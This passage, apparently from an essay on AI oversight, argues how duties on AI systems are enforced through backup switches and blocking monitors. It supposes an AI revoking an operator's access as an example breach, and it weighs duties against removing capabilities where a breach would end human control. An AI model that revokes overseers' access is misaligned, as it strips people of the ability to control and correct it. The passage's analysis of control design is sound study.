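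Enforcement therefore has to rely on an ability that the breach leaves intact, such as a second switch or a monitor that blocks the command. A duty is most useful where people can detect a breach and reverse its effects, as when an AI revokes an operator's access and another administrator can restore it. The duty also gives developers a precise standard for training and testing. If a single breach would permanently end human control, it is better to make the AI unable to take the action than to forbid it.
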